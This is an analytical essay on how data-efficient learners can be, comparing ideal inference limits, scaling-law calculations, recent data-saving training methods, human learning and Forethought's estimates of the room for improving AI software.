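| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, reduced data | Test puzzles | 31% | Public evaluation |
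| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Training and test puzzles | 40.3% | Public evaluation |
| Brute-force search through rules | None | 40% | Private evaluation |
| OpenAI's o3 (2024) | Internet-scale data | 87.5% | Semi-private evaluation |

Current language models have almost solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 98.5% in November 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The models had already learned from enormous amounts of other data, so their scores don't show how much a learner can learn from one puzzle alone.

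The comparison with U-Net does, since both networks saw only the puzzle, but the two also differ in design. Liao and Gu built CompressARC so that swapping colors, reordering the examples, or rotating or flipping the grids changes its output in the same way. They also gave it operations suited to grids, such as shifting by one pixel, and used the benchmark's training puzzles to decide which operations to include. The gain from 0.75% to 20% therefore comes partly from a prior that people designed, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of compression. The brute-force search reached 40% with no training because programmers had already written the kinds of rules it could combine.

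CompressARC also only approximates the shortest description. Its objective leaves out the bits needed to write down the network's weights. At 32 bits each, the weights would take 2.4 million bits, far more than the puzzle does. In practice, the network's main limit is its set of operations. For example, it can continue a pattern over a short distance but not a long one.

Symbolic programs avoid the problem of describing weights. In *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2022), Yang and Piantadosi tested a learner that searches through programs for generating strings and gives shorter programs a higher prior. They gave it examples from 74 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one such language, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. None of the examples were strings marked as wrong, but the learner found the rule from a small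 amount of data in almost all cases.

A learner can find the correct rule from correct examples alone because a rule that allows too much spreads its probability over too many strings. Suppose each string has one to five a's and the same number of b's, in a fixed order, with all five lengths equally likely. The correct rule gives each string a probability of 1/5. A looser rule that chooses the same lengths but allows any order of letters needs one more bit per letter, or six more bits per string on average. If the program for the correct rule is 30 bits longer, its shorter encoding of the strings makes up the difference after about five strings. This is the same trade-off as in MDL's two-part codes. Yang and Piantadosi's learner shows that a very general prior can work with few examples when the right program is short enough for a search to find.

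### More computation on the same text

Nobody can search for the shortest description of a large body of text, but ordinary training can still get more from that text. The table breaks down Kim and colleagues' estimates for training on 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. The standard recipe already uses the best network size and number of passes over the data.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data the standard recipe would need |
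|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 | 1 × |
| Stronger penalty on weights, one network of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 × |
| Average of unlimited networks with 300 million parameters each | 3.27 | Not reported |
| Average of unlimited networks of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 × |

Some of the gains do not depend on extrapolation. One network with 1.4 billion parameters and a suitable penalty did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much data. Averaging five such networks raised this to 3.75 times. Even an average of three networks with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than that estimated for a single network of unlimited size.

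Kim and his co-authors got better results from averaging when they took the settings that were best for a single network, roughly doubled the number of passes and halved the penalty, so that each network overfitted more. They cite a theory of why this might help, in which a single network tends to learn only one of several features that each predict the answer, and separate networks learn different ones.

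A single small network can keep most of this gain. The researchers generated text with eight averaged networks, then trained one 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best conventionally trained network of the same size and 3.32 for the eight averaged networks. A network trained partly on text from one earlier network of the same size also beat that earlier network. The generated text contained no new information about the world, so these gains came entirely from better use of the original 200 million tokens.

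Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed for further training on mathematical text. They trained eight copies of an existing language model on 4 billion tokens and averaged them. The averaged model scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly above the 39.2% of a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. But the comparison model kept its original training settings, so some of the reduction comes from better settings. Changing only the batch size (the amount of text processed between updates of the weights) raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5% on the 4 billion tokens.

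Later work reports a larger saving on even less text. A benchmark called Slowrun provides 100 million tokens of web text and, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* describes it, sets essentially no limit on computation. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an average of networks with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, did as well as a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold saving in text. This can't be compared directly with the factor of 5.17, because the baselines and the amounts of text differ. The networks together had 180 parameters per training token, 3,600 times as many as under the usual rule for saving computation.

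Nobody knows how much of these savings would remain for the largest models. The experiments by Kim and colleagues went up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves extrapolate to a constant saving beyond that. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, thousands of times more than the largest experiment used.

### What unlimited parameters could save

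Larger networks usually need less data to reach the same loss, so one might hope to solve the problem with size alone. A formula from 2022 suggests that this would help only up to a point. It comes from the study of language model training known as the Chinchilla paper, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues. For a network with N parameters that reads D tokens once, they estimated

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

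The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second is the loss added because the network is finite, and the third is the loss added because the data is finite.

Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to N × D. Suppose a developer has divided a fixed budget between N and D in the best way. Increasing N by 1% and reducing D by 1% should then make no difference to the loss. The change reduces the parameter term by 0.34% of its value and raises the data term by 0.28% of its value, so the two amounts are equal only if

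parameter term = (0.28 ÷ 0.34) × data term = 0.82 × data term

With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total loss. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

The result doesn't depend on the size of the original model. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in size. Ten times as many parameters reduce the data needed by a factor of 3.7, and a hundred times as many reduce it by a factor of 6. The limit depends little on the exact constants. If both exponents were 0.35, for example, it would be about 7.2. Dwarkesh Podcast rounds the limit to about ten and estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample efficient than these models, so it concludes that people must be on a different curve.

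The factor of 8.5 assumes that the original model had the best size for its training budget. Developers often train smaller models on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues mention ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of 20. If a model has a hundredth of the best number of parameters for its data, its parameter term is 4.8 times as large. The same calculation gives a possible saving of about a factor of 300, because much of the data used to train such a model compensates for its small size.

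More importantly, the formula was fitted to the losses of single networks that read fresh text once. Other learners can have different constants or follow a different curve, as the experiments with fixed text show. With the standard recipe of Kim and colleagues, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, although according to the formula adding parameters always lowers the loss. With a stronger penalty on weights, the part of the loss that depends on size fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, much faster than the formula's 1/N^0.34. Averaging several networks gave a lower estimated loss than a single network of unlimited size could reach on the same text.

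Cowsik and colleagues propose splitting the formula's data term into two parts, one for facts about the world and one for general patterns that occur in many kinds of data. Training on data generated by random programs could then reduce the second part without additional natural text. The split is a hypothesis that fits their results, but they have not measured how large each part is for language.

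The exponent of the data term matters most in the long run. With an exponent of 0.28, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. For a model that has a fixed number of parameters and contains the true source, MDL theory says the extra loss per prediction falls in proportion to 1/n, so halving it takes only twice as many examples. Natural text probably doesn't come from such a simple source, and even an ideal learner might improve slowly on it. The methods Kim and colleagues tested reduced the data needed by a roughly constant factor, with fitted exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 for all three recipes. A learner with a higher exponent would reduce it by a larger factor the more text it had, and the Chinchilla formula does not rule out such a learner.

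## What the ideals say about the room for better AI software

TabPFN, the Slowrun networks and the recipes that Kim and colleagues tested mostly needed between a tenth and a half as much data as an ordinary method. Those factors don't show how far improvement could go. Some writers have started from the limits of inference to estimate that, and others from the human brain.

### Three frames of a falling apple

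In *That Alien Message* (2008), a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about the limits of inference, a civilization where Einsteins are common receives pictures from another universe at one bit per second. Each picture has about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte, and ten years pass between pictures. After four pictures, the physicists have laws of motion that predict the fifth almost exactly.

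Yudkowsky argues that people, even Einstein, come nowhere near using what they see efficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He agrees that there is a limit: on average, one more bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and those predicting a 1 have a total weight of p. With probability p the bit is 1 and rules out a weight of 1 − p, and with probability 1 − p it is 0 and rules out a weight of p. The expected weight ruled out is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. An improbable bit can rule out far more than half, but such bits are rare. The mutual-information bound expresses the same idea in bits.

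Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't get near the bound on inference. He says that people who hear there is a bound wrongly assume it must be close to what they are used to.

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that the apple passage is wrong or at least misleading. Three frames can show that an apple accelerates downward, but many laws would produce that motion. The ground might pull on all objects equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Two apples falling side by side would even seem to be evidence against Newton's explanation, because they don't visibly approach each other. Their mutual attraction is a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle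 breeze on an apple.

More frames of the same scene soon stop helping, because the twenty-first shows little that the first twenty did not. Likewise, the fourth picture in Yudkowsky's story adds hardly anything. Telling competing physical laws apart takes a different kind of observation. For example, to measure the gravitational attraction between two objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out moving air.

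An ideal learner would face the same difficulty. If two laws give the same probability to every pixel, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, as it did for the two programs that began with the same run of zeros, so the learner's preference between them depends only on its prior. Solomonoff's learner has every computable hypothesis under consideration before the first frame arrives, so Yudkowsky's claim is literally true of it, but the claim means little unless the learner gives general relativity substantial weight.

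Defenders of the passage reply that the equations of general relativity are short, and that a program simulating them with no limit on running time might need only a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. A few photographs contain megabytes, which is more than enough to single out a program of that size. Real photographs also contain clues that titotal's argument leaves out, such as shadows and the way water drops bend light.

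To predict pixels, a hypothesis must describe the camera, the light, the apple and the planet as well as the physical laws, and these descriptions may take far more bits than the laws themselves. The extra bits don't affect the comparison between two hypotheses that need the same descriptions. But "things accelerate downward" needs no description of the planet, so program length could favor a false law like this because it is easier to connect to the picture.

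On the narrow question, titotal has the better argument, and *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* agrees that three frames are not nearly enough. The picture's size in megabytes only sets an upper limit on how much it could reveal, and most of that data has no bearing on gravity. The objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's broader point, because it gives no reason to think that people extract most of the evidence in their observations. Neither side estimates how much people miss.

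### A floor on the number of tokens

For language models, one can at least calculate a minimum amount of data. Because data can't reveal more bits about an unknown quantity than they contain,

tokens needed ≥ bits of knowledge that the learner lacks ÷ most bits that one token can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 entries carries at most 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. Suppose, for illustration, that a capable model needs between 10⁹ and 10¹² bits of knowledge. It would then need at least about 6 × 10⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁰ tokens of training data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the training sets of leading open models at 15 to 40 trillion tokens. The upper figure, 40 trillion, is about 700 to 700,000 times that minimum.

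A token carries 17 bits only if all the entries in the vocabulary are equally likely, and ordinary text is much more predictable. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* assumes about one bit per character and four characters per token, or four bits per token. Tokens carry more than that for a learner that can't yet predict text well, so four bits is a rough average and 17 is the only safe maximum. Much of the information in a token, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, is useless later, and other tokens repeat facts the learner has already learned.

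The amount of knowledge is even less certain, but one guide is how much models can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. On random data, which can only be memorized, the networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this with an earlier estimate to give a range of two to four bits per parameter.

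At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network would need about 280 million parameters to hold 10⁹ bits and 280 billion to hold 10¹². The Dwarkesh Podcast puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, which could hold 1.8 × 10¹³ bits if the same rate applied to networks thousands of times larger than those tested. The table gives the minimum number of tokens needed to learn each amount of knowledge, under three assumptions about how many useful bits a token supplies.

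| Knowledge the learner lacks | 17 bits per token | 4 bits per token | 0.1 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ bits | 59 million tokens | 250 million | 10 billion |
| 10¹² bits | 59 billion | 250 billion | 10 trillion |
| 1.8 × 10¹³ bits | 1.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 180 trillion |

The last entry exceeds the 40 trillion tokens in the largest of those training sets. If only a tenth of a bit per token were useful, a model trained on such a set could not fill its memory, however well it learned. That figure is hypothetical, but it shows that the apparent room for improvement depends almost entirely on the number of useful bits per token, which nobody has measured.

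Storage capacity also probably overstates what a model needs, because a network may fill its memory with accidental details of its training text. For comparison, a person has taken in about 200 million words by adulthood, according to Dwarkesh Podcast. If each word is one token of at most 17 bits, that person can have learned at most 3.4 × 10⁹ bits from language alone. This is close to the bottom of the range, although it excludes what people inherit or learn through their senses.

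Today's networks certainly don't learn at the maximum rate. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which transformers stored two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact in training, but only one bit after 100. An ideal learner would need only one exposure to a clearly stated fact. This doesn't prove a thousandfold waste of data, because the exposures can come from training on the same sentence repeatedly, which takes more computation but no new text.

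The floor limits how quickly a learner can extract missing information from text, so it falls to zero tokens if a developer has already supplied that information in the learner's starting weights. Knowledge that an ideal learner could work out for itself, such as how to play chess well from the rules, also adds nothing to the floor.

A practical learner may also be unable to get near a low floor. The 256-bit seed of a pseudorandom generator would fit into 16 tokens, but if the generator is secure, no fast learner can predict its output from any number of examples. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a very large improvement in sample efficiency, but it doesn't show that one is possible either.

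### Two hundred million words against trillions of tokens

The human brain is better evidence than the ideals because it is a real learner. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares the 200 million words that a person hears and reads by adulthood with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train leading models. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens sees 50,000 times as much data as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion sees a million times as much. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", which fits only the top of his range.

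Some people object that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold a trained network, since leading models take up terabytes. He suggests that evolution instead found good settings and goals for learning. The genome's information content partly supports him. Its three billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold 6 × 10⁹ bits. Even at a tenth of a useful bit per token, 60 billion tokens, less than 1% of 40 trillion tokens, could supply that much.

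However, the size of a genome doesn't limit how many examples it can save. In the parity task that Pinon and colleagues analyzed, the ability to reuse one rule at every position took few bits to describe, but the number of examples it saved grew with the length of the strings. A short piece of inherited structure could likewise save a learner more text than its length suggests. Nobody knows how much of the gap this explains.

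Experiments show that prior knowledge matters a great deal in particular tasks. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 study by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game so that players couldn't recognize its objects. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the altered game, compared with under two for the original. Similar changes hardly affected a learning program that had never known what ladders and monsters look like. But most of the knowledge the players could no longer use probably came from their own lives, and a count of lifetime experience already includes that.

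Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why trained models still need so much data for each new skill. AI companies hire hundreds of experts to demonstrate a single kind of office work, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. His evidence comes from what companies buy, not from a controlled comparison with people. The *Dissolving* post observes, by contrast, that a trained model often picks up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its input. Both can be true, because a notation takes few bits to specify and expert judgment may take many.

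Another objection is that people also learn from their senses. The post estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12, which is 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens at four bits each. Patel puts all sensory experience up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At four bits per token, that is thousands of times less than the post's estimate for the eyes alone. As with the frames of the apple, neither count measures how much of the signal is useful.

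People who are blind or deaf from birth provide a more direct test of whether the volume of sensory data explains human learning. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of this data is visual. People born blind learn without it and aren't far less capable. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent. These cases make it unlikely that sight accounts for most of the gap, but touch, movement and the freedom to choose what to explore could still contribute a lot.

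Another explanation is size. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, and if each corresponds to one parameter, the brain is 20 to 30 times as large as a model with 5 trillion parameters. Patel responds that, under the Chinchilla formula, even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about ten. Size could matter more for small models. According to the post, the computer in a current Tesla has room for about 32 billion parameters, so the car's network is thousands of times smaller than a driver's brain.

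Byrnes doubts that the brain is just a very large language model, because the brain's circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. He also points out that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. In reply, the post gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still far more practice than a teenager gets.

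These objections make the size of the gap very uncertain, but they don't eliminate it. A brain with a human genome and a human childhood can learn to reason and write after 200 million words, so that sample efficiency is physically possible. This doesn't show whether software on computer chips could match it at an affordable cost.

### Where 6 to 16 orders of magnitude come from

Forethought's estimates concern training compute, and they also start from the brain. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how much more efficient training could become after AI can fully automate AI research. They assume that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years), or 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and that the first AI able to do all of this research takes 10²⁸ operations to train. The gap is four orders of magnitude, or two to six once they allow for uncertainty.

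They then list ways to improve on human learning.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data than a person sees in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 × |
| A larger share of relevant material | 3 to 10 × |
| Material of higher quality | 3 to 300 × |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 × |
| Changes like those behind differences in human ability | 3 to 10 × |
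| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 × |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 × |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,300, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high ones gives about 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders needed to match human learning gives the total of 6 to 16.

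In their companion note, Davidson and colleagues add the same 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to a gap of five, which gives 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. The gap is one order larger here because they assume the same limit but a less efficient starting point, a model trained with 10²⁹ operations instead of 10²⁸.

Most of these figures are guesses about how much each factor might matter, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. They couldn't have been derived from the definition of an ideal learner, because that definition ignores how much computation learning takes, which is what the figures estimate.

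The largest item, a smaller network trained on more data, would actually lower sample efficiency. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the brain has far too many synapses for the roughly 10⁹ moments of experience in a life. According to the Chinchilla formula, a network with about 260 million parameters could reach the same loss as one with 10¹⁴ parameters trained on 10⁹ data points. It would use about 47,000 times less computation but need about eight times as much data. Forethought warns that the brain may not follow the formula at all.

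The items for more relevant and better material don't require a better learner either. They amount to a better teacher, like the one who could name the right rule out of 1,024. Only gains in the learning process itself, such as a better algorithm, resemble the difference between an ordinary learner and an ideal one, and Forethought puts that item at 3 to 30.

The limit also depends on whether an improvement is used to make AI more capable or to reduce the computation it needs. Forethought means its figures as upward limits, which concern how capable AI could become with a fixed amount of computation. An improvement of 16 orders of magnitude would let 10²⁸ operations achieve what 10⁴⁴ would have achieved with the starting software. Downward limits concern how much less computation could produce the same capability. A reduction of 16 orders of magnitude from 10²⁸ would leave 10¹² operations,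 about what a network with 500 billion active parameters uses to process one token. No one expects to train a general AI with so little, and Forethought says that the downward limits could be much smaller.

Upward limits are also hard to set because there may be little left to gain on a fixed kind of text. Under the Chinchilla formula, the best network trained with 10²⁸ operations would have a loss only about 0.05 above 1.69, the loss with unlimited parameters and data. Sixteen further orders of magnitude could remove at most that 0.05. The formula may not hold so far beyond the models it describes, and 1.69 isn't a proven minimum. A small difference in average loss can also hide large differences on rare and difficult problems. Still, further orders of magnitude would have to appear mainly as better performance on such problems or on new kinds of data, and the theory of prediction provides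 no way to convert these gains into equivalent amounts of training computation.

The distance to the limit affects how long progress could accelerate. In Forethought's model, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress speeds up while r is above 1. The median starting value is 1.2, and r falls in equal steps to zero at the limit, so it reaches 1 after a sixth of the distance. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates for about 1.8 of them and then slows. If it is 6 orders away, progress accelerates for only one, and if it is 16 away, for about 2.7. The timing depends heavily on a list of guesses and on the assumption that r falls steadily.

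### When saving data costs computation

Forethought measures software progress by the computation needed to reach a given capability, so some gains in sample efficiency count as losses. For example, a new method that needs a fifth of the data but a hundred times the computation would count as a hundred times worse, even though a developer who has run out of text may want to use it.

Many ways of saving data replace new observations with more computation on old ones. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that learns a model of each game, uses it to predict the results of possible moves, and keeps reanalyzing its past experience. After the equivalent of two hours of play, its average score on a set of Atari games was more than twice the human baseline, although on Private Eye it scored 100 against a human score of about 70,000.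 The post also describes a project that trained a network to rewrite related documents and then used the rewritten text for training. This recovered up to about 60% of the gain from having 20 times as much unique text, but it required training the rewriter and generating the new documents.

Learning from fewer examples doesn't always take more computation. Binary search saves both, and so can a better prior. In another experiment from the post, networks trained first on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns from simple grid simulations then learned from real text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as networks without this preparation, and reached a lower loss. Gwern conjectures in *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* that training very large networks with unusually big updates could save both data and computation, as the brain may do. We can't tell from the ideal learners whether such methods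 exist, because their definitions don't take computation into account.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* notes that the best use of a computing budget depends on which resource is scarce. Kim and colleagues recommend methods that use more computation because the supply of computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text. That reasoning fails in the software intelligence explosion that Forethought studies, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software while the amount of hardware stays the same. Any extra computation that a training method needs must then come out of other uses, including experiments to find better methods.

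Forethought's equations give a rough estimate of how much software progress would slow if experiments took more computation. With its median settings, the pace of progress is proportional to the computation available for experiments raised to the power of 0.3. If every experiment took ten times as much computation, researchers could run a tenth as many, and progress would be about half as fast (10^0.3 ≈ 2). If every experiment took 480 times as much, like the data-saving network with 300 million parameters that Kim and colleagues trained, progress would be less than a sixth as fast. Researchers could reduce the slowdown by testing ideas on small networks first, but some ideas that work at a small scale fail at a larger one.

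Past progress may also be a poor guide to what researchers can achieve on fixed hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It suspects that much of this came from better data, and that some of the rest came from methods that help only as training runs grow. In one study, switching from an older design to a transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Without larger training runs, the savings from such methods would stop growing.

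Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that the nearly fixed supply of hardware could prevent a software intelligence explosion. If software had improved only half as fast with training computation held constant, the median estimate of r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Forethought classes this as a shortage of computation because it would arise however much data there was. It still expects AI to match or exceed human sample efficiency by the end of a software intelligence explosion, whether through better training, learning from context, artificial data or an entirely new approach. But it says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved so far.

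Using more computation to learn from fewer examples looks better once the research is done and AI systems have to learn jobs for which little data exists. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience of a single occupation. But for a job that only one person does, an AI might have to learn by watching that person. Extra computation per example could be worthwhile there, because the developer runs it only once and every copy of the trained system can use the result.
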